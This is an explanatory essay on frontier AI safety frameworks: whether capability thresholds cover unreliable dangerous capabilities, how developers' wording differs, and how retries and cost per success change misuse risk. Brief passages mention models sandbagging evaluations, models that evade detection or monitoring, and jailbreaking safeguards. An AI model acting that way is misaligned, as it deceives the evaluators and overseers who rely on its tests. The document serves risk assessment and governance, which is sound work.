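# Should unreliable dangerous capabilities trigger the same safeguards as reliable ones?

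## What is a capability threshold, and when is a capability unreliable?

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which an AI developer has promised to put stronger safeguards around a model. For instance, a company might promise that once a model can help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the company will release it only with filters that block such help. Documents that contain these promises are generally called frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" refers to the most capable current models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

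Promises of this kind are easiest to keep when a model clearly can or clearly cannot do the dangerous thing, but many models fall somewhere in between. A model might produce a working cyberattack once in fifty attempts, or give a few people good laboratory advice and mislead the rest. Should such a capability bring the same safeguards as one that works nearly every time, lighter ones, or none? A malicious user can try again after a failure, so a low success rate is less reassuring than it looks. But trying again does not fix every kind of failure, and safeguards also burden everyone else.

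### How a safety framework works

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, and nine of them had set capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

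The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes these policies as sets of if-then commitments, in which the developer takes a stated action if a model meets a stated condition. In practice, the developer picks a danger and works out how someone could cause it, usually with specialists in the field. It then writes down the capability that would make the risk intolerable without safeguards. It tests new models for that capability before release, and often during training. If a model has the capability, the developer applies safeguards, and if the safeguards are inadequate, it withholds the model.

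Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or theft. They include refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of accounts, checks on who gets access, and protection of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without most of the other protections. Some frameworks list the required safeguards in advance. Others call for a second assessment to measure the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

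A threshold usually concerns a particular kind of user as well as the model. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno describes a harmful outcome as lying beyond a gate that each actor approaches with a ladder. The ladder already has some rungs, such as money, training, equipment or materials, and a model can add more. The same model may bring a trained virologist up to the gate but leave a novice, with little or basic training in the field, far below it. Frameworks differ considerably in how they describe this person. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared the policies of twelve developers and found that one gives the attacker's education, time and budget, while several describe no attacker at all.

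Many of the measures in these frameworks are voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), but California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds. Companies also rewrite their frameworks often. For example, METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's between February and May 2026.

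### How developers test for dangerous capabilities

Developers mostly rely on what Zhang calls automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials.

In an automated assessment, the model works without human help. It answers exam questions, responds to open-ended prompts or carries out a multi-step task, such as breaking into a practice computer. Testers can repeat the same task hundreds of times because no person has to take part in each run, so this is the natural way to measure how often a model succeeds. However, the score does not reflect the back-and-forth of real misuse, in which a person notices an error, asks again and supplies what the model lacks.

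In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers. A virologist might spend days asking a model to plan an experiment or find the fault in a failed one, and then judge how useful the help was. This measures the quality of the model's assistance and can reveal weaknesses that fixed lists of questions miss. The result depends heavily on which experts took part and what resources they had.

A human uplift trial measures how much better people do with a model than with other available resources. Organisers assign volunteers to work either with the model or without it, usually with ordinary internet search, and compare how the two groups do on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. The difference between the groups is the uplift. A model can give flawless advice and still provide no uplift if people could have found the same advice with a search engine. The word "uplift" implies an improvement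 that a trial may not find, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label. These trials come closest to testing the concern behind most thresholds, but they are slow and expensive. The Frontier Model Forum points out that they also remove some of an attacker's obstacles, because the organisers supply the laboratory, the materials and a clear goal.

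The result of any test depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. A model may look harmless only because it was trained to refuse. Developers therefore often test a version that seldom refuses, give it tools such as a web browser, refine the prompts and sometimes train it further on the task, to match what a determined attacker could get out of it. More effort may always reveal more capability, so OpenAI, in a framework that METR quotes, treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Elicitation effort also includes the number of attempts, and Zhang asks whether five attempts at a task or a hundred better reflect the time and money an attacker can spend.

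### Why the same model gives different results

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to these probabilities. Two runs from the same request can therefore diverge at any token.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and at zero the software always takes the most probable one. Answers still vary at zero, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to the way servers handle requests. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the chips add up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different sum, which is enough to change the choice when two tokens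 are nearly tied. The company's researchers sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical up to his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Small differences between runs grow when a model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools. One run may open the right file first and find the flaw in a program, while another starts elsewhere and reaches its limit before finding it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents and found that they often diverge within the first few percent of the text and then settle into different strategies. Results also vary because tools may respond late or return errors, and because users phrase the same request in different ways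 and do different things with the answer.

### Four senses of "unreliable"

A model may succeed in only a few of its attempts at the same task. Suppose testers ask a model a hundred times to break into a practice server, starting afresh each time, and it gets in five times. Success on any given run is a matter of chance, so an attacker who keeps trying is likely to get in eventually.

A model can get the same average by succeeding reliably on a few tasks and always failing the rest. Suppose testers set up a hundred different servers, and the model breaks into the same five on every try and never into the other 95. Its average is again five percent, but another hundred tries at those 95 would gain nothing. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an average score cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks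 from one that fails at random at the same rate. The danger here depends on whether the five servers resemble any that someone would want to attack.

Sometimes success depends on who is using the model. If a hundred novices each spent a month with the same model trying to grow a harmless virus in a laboratory, five might succeed because they ask precise questions, notice when an answer makes no sense and have steady hands. The other 95 might follow a wrong instruction and get stuck. Five percent is then the share of users who succeed, and it means little unless we know how many people like those five might want to do harm.

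A model can also make partial progress without reaching the goal. Suppose an attack on a company's network takes ten steps, and the model always completes the first seven but never the eighth. Its success rate is zero, but its user has only three steps left. A skilled hacker might finish those in an afternoon, though a novice might never manage it. A second model may also be good at the step where the first one fails, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that testing one model at a time can miss such combinations.

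Real models mix these patterns. A model may break into some servers every time, break into others occasionally, and get stuck halfway through the rest. A success rate of "five percent" is therefore ambiguous unless it is specified as per attempt, per task or per user.

Researchers disagree about whether "capability" includes reliability. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capability to include both what a system can do and how competently it does it. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses "accuracy" for the chance that a model gives a right answer in one attempt and "capability" for whether it can produce a right answer at all, so a success rate of just over one in a thousand can count as capability. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction between aptitude, a model's performance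 at its best, and unreliability, the gap between its best and worst performance.

Whether to call a capability unreliable depends on what it is used for. Rabanser and colleagues borrow their standards from aviation and nuclear power, where a system has to behave the same way every time and a machine that usually fails is useless. An attacker who can tolerate failures, however, may need only one success.

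### A low success rate and low confidence

A model's low success rate is different from testers' uncertainty about how often it succeeds. Suppose one company runs a model 1,000 times on a task and sees 20 successes. It can be fairly confident that the model succeeds about 2% of the time. A second company runs its own model five times and sees five failures. That model may be incapable of the task, or it may have a 20% success rate, which would still produce five failures in a row about a third of the time.

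Too few runs can make an erratic model seem much stronger or weaker than it is. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, illustrates how misleading a single run can be. Repeating a test does not remove other sources of doubt. The testers may have put too little effort into elicitation, the model may have underperformed on purpose (sandbagging), or the stand-in task may be harder than the real one. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises caution when a test finds no danger, since the result may reflect the test's design. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

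Better testing can reduce uncertainty about what a model can do, but after a thousand runs a company still has to decide whether a low success rate, such as two in a hundred, is too high. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers have released models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons. Those developers were responding to uncertainty, so their decisions don't show what they would do about a model that they knew could succeed, but only rarely.

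### Who bears the cost of a wrong answer

Safeguards affect ordinary users as well as attackers. A filter that blocks help with pathogens will also block some students and vaccine researchers, and an identity check slows down a security engineer testing her own company's network. If a capability almost never works, even after many tries, applying full safeguards to it burdens these users and adds little safety.

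Developers need to know before a test what result will count as crossing a threshold. Without a rule about reliability, a company under pressure to release can decide that a two percent success rate falls below the threshold, while a more cautious competitor decides that the same rate crosses it. California law now holds large developers to their own frameworks, so a vague threshold can also become a legal problem.

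If safeguards come too late, the risk falls on the public, and the people who would suffer in an epidemic or an attack on a hospital had no part in setting the threshold. As Zhang stresses, nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer publishes them. Anyone with a copy can then remove the safeguards and try a harmful task as many times as their computers allow.

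## Do the published thresholds require a capability to be reliable?

Most published thresholds do not explicitly require a capability to be reliable. Among five major developers' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, only the one in Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* contains the word "reliably". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) base their thresholds on how much a model helps. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses whether the model is a material factor in an attack, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses how much extra harm to expect. The companies do mention reliability elsewhere, mainly when discussing cyberattacks, AI systems that evade human control, and their own safeguards.

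Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026. Google and Meta published their current versions in April 2026, and Amazon's text is undated. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. The company was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework's thresholds to a new model on September 1. Seven other developers on METR's list, including Microsoft, xAI and NVIDIA, have their own frameworks, whose wording may differ.

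### Thresholds that call for dependable results

A model crosses Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it gives expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable someone outside the field to "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. The instruction must also provide material uplift beyond public research and existing tools such as internet search.

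In Amazon's threshold, "reliably" describes what the user achieves, not each answer the model gives. A model could make occasional mistakes and still cross the threshold if its users could notice them and finish the task. But if most users still failed in the laboratory, the model would not cross it, even if all its answers were correct. Amazon gives no percentage, so its testers have to decide what success rate counts as reliable.

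Amazon's testing rules are somewhat at odds with the word "reliably." The company runs what it calls maximal capability evaluations, which look for the outer bounds of what a model can do, whereas "reliably" concerns what it usually does. The two can fit together if testers first find the prompts and tools that work best and then measure how often people succeed with them. But a single impressive result in such a test would not show that the model had crossed the threshold.

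Other thresholds implicitly require some reliability. Anthropic has a separate threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for" the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic uses "scarce" to mean that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have this expertise. A specialist whose designs nearly always failed would be of little use, so a substitute presumably has to be right reasonably often.

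How often a model must be right depends on who is using it. Anthropic has in mind a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Such a team could test the model's suggestions and discard the bad ones. A model that was frequently wrong might therefore replace a specialist the team lacked, but be useless to a novice who couldn't tell good suggestions from bad. Specialists also often fail when working on something new, so a model wouldn't have to be perfect to match them.

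Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research deals with the problem more directly, by using cost in place of a required success rate. One way to reach the threshold is for models to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive costs, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. A model that needed many attempts could still qualify if the total cost, including failures, stayed within that limit. Similarly, several of Meta's cyberattack scenarios involve a model achieving a result for significantly less money or time than would otherwise be feasible. None of the five companies sets a numerical cost limit of this kind for biological weapons.

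### Thresholds based on help

Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A person can receive significant help and still fail. For example, a tutor who raises a student's chance of passing an exam from zero to one in three has helped significantly, even though the student will probably fail.

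Anthropic's recommendations for this threshold support that reading. Under them, developers should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using a model or by stealing its weights. Someone's chance of success can rise a lot and still be low. The recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it expects to meet them at this level but cannot guarantee it.

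In October 2024, Anthropic listed the ways it had fallen short of its policy in the first year. One was that some tests had lacked "best-of-N" sampling, in which a model produces several answers and testers keep the best. Counting this as a shortcoming also suggests that first-attempt success was not all that mattered.

OpenAI's threshold requires somewhat more than help. At the level it calls High, a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same people could have done with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI defines novices as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. If a model "enables" people to create a threat, at least some of them must be able to finish. The wording doesn't specify whether novices in general must be able to do so, or only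 a few.

OpenAI's reason for the threshold supports the reading that enabling a few novices is enough. The danger it describes is a significant increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups, which a small number of successful novices could cause. But OpenAI could have written that a model enables *some* novices, and a strict reader might conclude that a model that fails nearly all of them does not enable "them".

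Meta lowered its threshold in April 2026. Its previous framework concerned models that would "uniquely enable" an attack, which Meta defines as being an essential controlling factor in the outcome. Its main standard is now whether a model could "substantially contribute", which means being a material factor. A model reaches Meta's High level if deploying it could substantially contribute to any of the company's threat scenarios. In one scenario, small cells of people with low or moderate skill gain enough scientific ability to succeed at complex chemical or biological work.

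The word "succeed" sets a standard for the outcome, but Meta does not specify how many cells must succeed or how often. A factor can also be material without being sufficient. If a cell needed a model's advice to get past one difficult step and had only a small chance of completing the rest, the model would still be a material factor in any attack that followed.

### Thresholds based on expected harm

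At Google, by contrast, a model reaches the Critical Capability Level for CBRN weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. A low success rate reduces expected harm, but the expected harm can still be large if an attack would kill enough people. For example, if a model raises the chance of an attack from zero to 5%, and the attack would kill 10,000 people, the model adds 500 expected deaths.

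Whether this crosses Google's threshold depends on what "at severe scale" describes. If it describes the expected harm, Google has to decide whether 500 deaths are severe, and a model with a lower success rate might fall short. If it describes the attack, the relevant number is 10,000, and any real increase in the chance of such an attack would count. Google does not say which it means or give a figure for severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

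In the April 2026 version, Google also introduced a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level. It applies when a model creates a material risk of CBRN attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. Google applies proportionate safeguards and risk review to these models. Only models that reach the higher threshold also need a safety case, a structured argument that the developer has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level.

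Google distinguishes the two levels by the size of the harm, not by how often the model works. A model that reliably helped people carry out small attacks would belong at the lower level, but one that occasionally helped someone carry out an enormous attack would belong there only if Google discounted the harm because it was unlikely.

### Thresholds for cyberattacks

Amazon leaves the word "reliably" out of its cyber threshold. A model crosses it if it enables a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Google uses the same expected-harm formula for cyber as for CBRN weapons. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold.

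OpenAI's cyber thresholds concern scale and breadth. A model is rated High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A high success rate matters less when attacks are automated, because the software can try many targets unattended. The next level, Critical, includes models that can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in "many" hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention.

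"Many" refers to the number of systems, not to the share of attempts that succeed. A model that got into fifty systems could meet this standard even if it needed a hundred attempts on each. Breaking into only one system, even on every attempt, would not be enough. When OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached Critical, it explained that the model could find and exploit such flaws across many well-protected systems, given the right tools and access, "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI did not include a success rate in that definition.

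Meta mentions reliability more than any other company does in its cyber thresholds. It wants to prevent outcomes including the automated discovery and "reliable exploitation" of critical unknown flaws in popular software, and it bases its High rating on "reliable and consistent success" at realistic, difficult challenges. But the examples that follow set a much lower standard. A model can qualify by breaking into one simulated corporate network, from start to finish and without setting off alarms, within ten attempts. It can also qualify with a working demonstration against one critical vulnerability in a popular program.

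A model that fails 95% of the time could still count as reliable under Meta's rules. If each attempt were independent, it would have about a 40% chance of breaking into a given network within ten attempts. With several networks to try, it would probably break into at least one.

Meta first screens out weaker models with simple hacking challenges. If a model's chance of solving these within ten attempts is below 75% in every category, Meta concludes that the model poses a moderate risk or less and does not test it on the difficult challenges. If every attempt at a challenge has the same chance of success, 75% within ten attempts corresponds to about 13% per attempt.

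### Where reliability matters more

OpenAI and Meta use much stronger language about reliability when the danger comes from the AI system itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document the company wrote to meet legal requirements, has several levels for loss of control. At the second level, a model can "reliably evade detection" across a variety of tests. Meta similarly looks for models that can avoid its monitoring "with high consistency".

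The companies do not explain the difference, but one plausible reason is what happens after a failure. A model that tries to deceive its developer and fails may be caught, and the developer can then retrain it or shut it down. Someone who fails to grow a virus at home may attract no attention and can start again. An occasional failure therefore does more to stop the deceptive model than to stop the person, so the danger from the model depends more on its consistency.

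Companies also refer to reliability when they judge safeguards. Amazon gives "preventing reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors" as an example of adequate protection. Anthropic's recommendations for novel weapons include making it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could "reliably jailbreak" a model (get around its safeguards with specially written prompts). Meta gives illustrative figures for a set of questions about biological weapons. A model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical jailbreaks.

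These standards allow some attackers to get through occasionally, which may be reasonable for an unreliable capability. If an attacker gets past the safeguards one time in ten, and the model's help then works one time in twenty, the attacker's overall chance of success is one in 200, if the two are independent. But a company assesses safeguards this way only after it has decided that a model crosses the threshold. If it decides that a success rate of one in twenty is too low to meet the threshold, it does not have to add the safeguards, and the attacker's chance stays at one in twenty.

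### The same model under five frameworks

Suppose a model without its safeguards enables one novice in twenty to make and release a known biological weapon that could kill thousands of people. With a search engine alone, one novice in a thousand would succeed. The model makes success fifty times more likely, but 95% of the novices who use it still fail.

| Framework | Main wording | Is reliability a condition? | What the wording concerns | Does the model cross? |
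|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "reliably produce and deploy" | Yes, explicitly | The user's result | Probably not |
| Anthropic | "significantly help" | No | Help to the user | Probably |
| OpenAI | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices | Partly implied by "enables" | Help and the user's result | Probably |
| Google | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | No, but probability counts | The harm that follows | Unclear without more information |
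| Meta | "substantially contribute" to a scenario in which small cells succeed | Partly implied by "succeed" | The model's part in the outcome | Probably, at the High level |

Whether a 5% success rate meets Amazon's threshold could depend on who succeeds, although Amazon's verdict seems the clearest because few people would call a 5% chance reliable. The threshold refers to "a" person without expertise, and a single person might be enough. Suppose that testers gave the same twenty novices several chances each, and one novice succeeded in each round. If the same careful novice succeeded every time, the model would have enabled that person to produce the weapon reliably. If a different novice got lucky each time, it would not have done so for anyone.

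Under Anthropic's wording, a fifty-fold increase looks like significant help. The recommendation attached to the threshold is to keep people from becoming significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, so the increase in likelihood seems more relevant than the typical user's experience. If the task were harmless, it would be more persuasive to object that an increase of about five percentage points is small and that most users gained nothing they could use.

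The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's threshold. If a hundred novices tried, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.1 to five, which is a large increase in the likelihood and frequency of attacks. Meta's wording leads to a similar result, because the model would be a material factor in nearly all of those successes. Meta's scenario also involves small cells rather than individuals. Members of a cell can share the work and check each other, so a cell might succeed more often than one time in twenty.

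Besides the success rate, Google would need to know how many people were likely to try and how much harm each success would do. If twenty people tried, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.02 to one. If hardly anyone was likely to try, the same model would add little expected harm.

The success rate without the model often matters more than the model's reliability. If one novice in twenty succeeds with the model, and one in twenty would succeed with only a search engine, the model provides no uplift and there is little reason to say it crosses Amazon's, OpenAI's or Google's thresholds. The same is true if nineteen in twenty succeed either way, so even a very reliable model might not cross them.

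The companies also choose different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Google compares it with a world without generative AI. In Meta's description of uplift studies, the comparison group may use existing AI models. If a competitor's model already helped one novice in twenty complete the task, a new model that did the same would show no uplift in such a study, but it would still show a large uplift against OpenAI's baseline.

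None of the companies gives a success rate that would settle these cases in advance. OpenAI sets scores beforehand that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold, but its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. The same people could therefore interpret a threshold differently from one model to the next.

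### What the law adds

California's Senate Bill 53 lets large developers write the thresholds it holds them to. Two companies could therefore both comply while disagreeing about whether a model that succeeds at a dangerous task one time in twenty crosses a threshold. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, also relies on developers to describe how they assess and reduce severe risks.

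OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both. The framework covers "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The 50-death figure is far below the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Because the harm is measured in a single incident, one success among many failures could be enough to cause it.

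Under this document, OpenAI estimates both the severity and the probability of harm, so a low success rate can still lower the assessed risk. The document's threshold for helping novices with biological weapons is almost word for word the High threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*, and it also leaves unclear how many novices must succeed. For cyberattacks, the document mentions reliability, which the older framework does not. One example for the second of its three levels is a model that shows "consistency in operations to scale damage or avoid discovery". Because this is an example and not part of the definition, it is unclear whether an inconsistent model could reach that level.

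## How far can repeated attempts make up for a low success rate?

Repeated attempts can turn a 1% success rate into near-certainty if every attempt has the same chance of working and failures have little consequence for the attacker. Some cyberattacks come close to meeting these conditions. Retrying helps much less if the attack can never work on some targets, or if a failure exposes the attacker or uses up scarce materials. It also helps less if the attacker can't immediately tell a working output from a failed one.

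### The basic formula

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next. The chance that k attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^k, so the attacker's chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a success rate of 1%, a hundred attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success.

The average number of attempts needed is 1/p. To see why, call this average T. The attacker always makes at least one attempt. With probability 1 − p, that first attempt fails, and the attacker is back at the start, needing another T attempts on average. So T = 1 + (1 − p)T, which gives T = 1/p.

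An attacker who can make only the average number of attempts needed for one success still has a good chance of failing. If each attempt has a small probability p of succeeding, that average is 1/p, and making 1/p attempts gives about a 63% chance of success. A 95% chance takes about three times as many.

| Success rate per attempt | Average attempts needed | Chance of success in 10 attempts | Chance of success in 100 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
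|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 89% | Nearly 100% | 14 |
| 5% | 20 | 40% | 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |

### How researchers report repeated attempts

AI researchers usually report the effect of retrying as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over a set of tasks. For example, Meta's cyber standard of success within ten attempts uses pass@10.

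The measure comes from research on programming. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credited it to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues and developed a better way to estimate it. They tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 short problems and checked its answers automatically. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with a hundred attempts at each.

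The simplest way to estimate pass@100 is to make 100 attempts at each problem and see whether any succeeds, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead made 200 attempts at each problem and calculated how often a random selection of k of them would include a success. With n attempts and c successes, this estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of the 200 attempts succeeded, a random 100 would include it half the time, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 0.5% into the retry formula gives a biased estimate, in this case only 39%.

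The best settings also depend on the number of attempts. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 worked best for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because a higher temperature produces more varied answers, making it more likely that at least one is right. A developer who tests a model at the best settings for one attempt may therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with a hundred.

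A pass rate means little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, notes that organisations allow different numbers of attempts, which makes their results hard to compare. It recommends setting the number before the test.

### What a success costs

Whether an attacker can afford 300 attempts depends on the price of each one. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, proposed in December 2025 that evaluators report the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives two examples from the company's tests of a leading model. In one, the model had to exploit a misuse of cryptography. It succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 a run, so each success cost about $224. In the other, it had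 to move through a network and exploit a known flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success.

If the runs in the first example are independent, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once within 41 runs, which cost about $156. A budget of $224 covers about 59 runs and gives a 64% chance. A 95% chance takes about 175 runs, or $667. In the second example, a 95% chance takes 71 runs and about $2,850. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when the success rate is low but the cost of succeeding is manageable, as in these examples.

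The expected cost is far higher than the cost of a successful run alone, which was $2.87 in the first example and $7.15 in the second. Successful runs are cheap because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while failed runs often continue to the limit, and an attacker has to pay for those too. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a thousand runs in which Anthropic's model searched OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but they warn that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight". All the runs cost just under $20,000, though they also produced several dozen other findings.

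A success rate based on few successes gives only a rough idea of the cost per success. Irregular does not state how many runs produced its figures, but one success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If that is what happened, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success from about $190 to $38,000.

The success rate also depends on how long each attempt lasts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular let models use many more tokens per attempt than testers usually allow. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million.

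An attacker with 50 million tokens could therefore make one long attempt or 25 short ones of 2 million tokens each. If every short attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the long attempt. But if the task took more than 2 million tokens to complete, no number of short attempts would be enough. AISI found that as the token limit per attempt rises, the number of tokens used per success first falls, because more runs have time to finish, and then increases, because runs that will fail anyway use up more tokens. It recommends calculating this number at several limits to find the lowest.

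*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a similar measure: the average cost of an attempt divided by the chance of a correct answer. The result is treated as infinite if the model can never solve the problem. The paper also compares this figure with the price of hiring a human expert. For misuse, that comparison is useful only if the attacker could find an expert willing to help. A model that costs $965 per success may add little for a criminal group with its own hackers, but a great deal for someone who doesn't know any hackers.

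Irregular acknowledges that costs differ between attackers. A sophisticated group might build better tools and pay less than the testers did, while a beginner who couldn't reproduce the testers' setup might pay more. Prices also change, and a task that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, so Irregular suggests rerunning tests regularly or reporting token counts along with prices. But new models aren't always cheaper to use. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that this OpenAI model cost about the same per success as its predecessor, GPT-5.5, or slightly more.

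### One target or any target

The retry formula can badly overestimate the value of trying again if it uses an average success rate and targets vary widely. Suppose a model breaks into servers 1% of the time on average. If each attempt has a 1% chance on every server, 300 attempts at one server have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. But if every attempt works on 1% of servers and none works on the rest, 300 attempts at a randomly chosen server still have only a 1% chance. Attempts at the same server are correlated in this second case, because they all succeed or all fail.

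Codex's results fell between these extremes. If each attempt had had a 28.8% chance of success on every problem, ten attempts would have solved 97% of the problems and a hundred would have solved practically all. Codex actually solved 70.2% with a hundred attempts, because the problems varied so much in difficulty. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which its chances per attempt were 90%, 17% and 0.5%. On the last one, there is about a 60% chance that all of a hundred attempts would fail.

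On any single problem, the chance of continued failure shrinks by the same factor with every attempt, as the formula predicts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the average over many problems falls much more slowly because the easy ones are soon solved and the hard ones remain. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) found that, for a small Llama model on the same 164 programming problems, the unsolved share fell roughly in proportion to k^−0.34, where k is the number of attempts. At that rate, each halving of the unsolved share multiplies the number of attempts needed by nearly eight.

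These differences seem to come almost entirely from the problems. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed five sessions in which a small model made 256 attempts at each of 500 maths problems. A problem's success rate barely changed between sessions. The correlation due to these changes was only about 0.0007, compared with about 0.4 for differences in difficulty. The retry formula is therefore a good guide for a single problem if testers know the success rate on that problem. If they know only the average over many problems, the formula gives an upper limit on the average chance of success.

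In older records that Bay and Yearick also analysed, two Llama models made 10,000 attempts at each maths problem and eventually solved at least 98% of the problems. Every problem in these sets has an answer, so the result does not show that enough attempts will succeed at almost any task. Repeated attacks on a server, for example, will fail if it has no flaw to find.

In cyber tests, a few bugs can account for most of a model's successes. In one test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the model's success rate at writing working exploits fell from 72.4% to 4.4% when the company left out the two easiest bugs. Anthropic's system card, as quoted in flyingpenguin's critical blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, says that "almost every successful run relies on the same two now-patched bugs". The lower rate is therefore more relevant to attacks on fully updated software, while the higher one would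 be more relevant to attacks on people who had not installed the updates. The 4.4% is also an average over many bugs, so it does not show whether retrying would work on any particular one.

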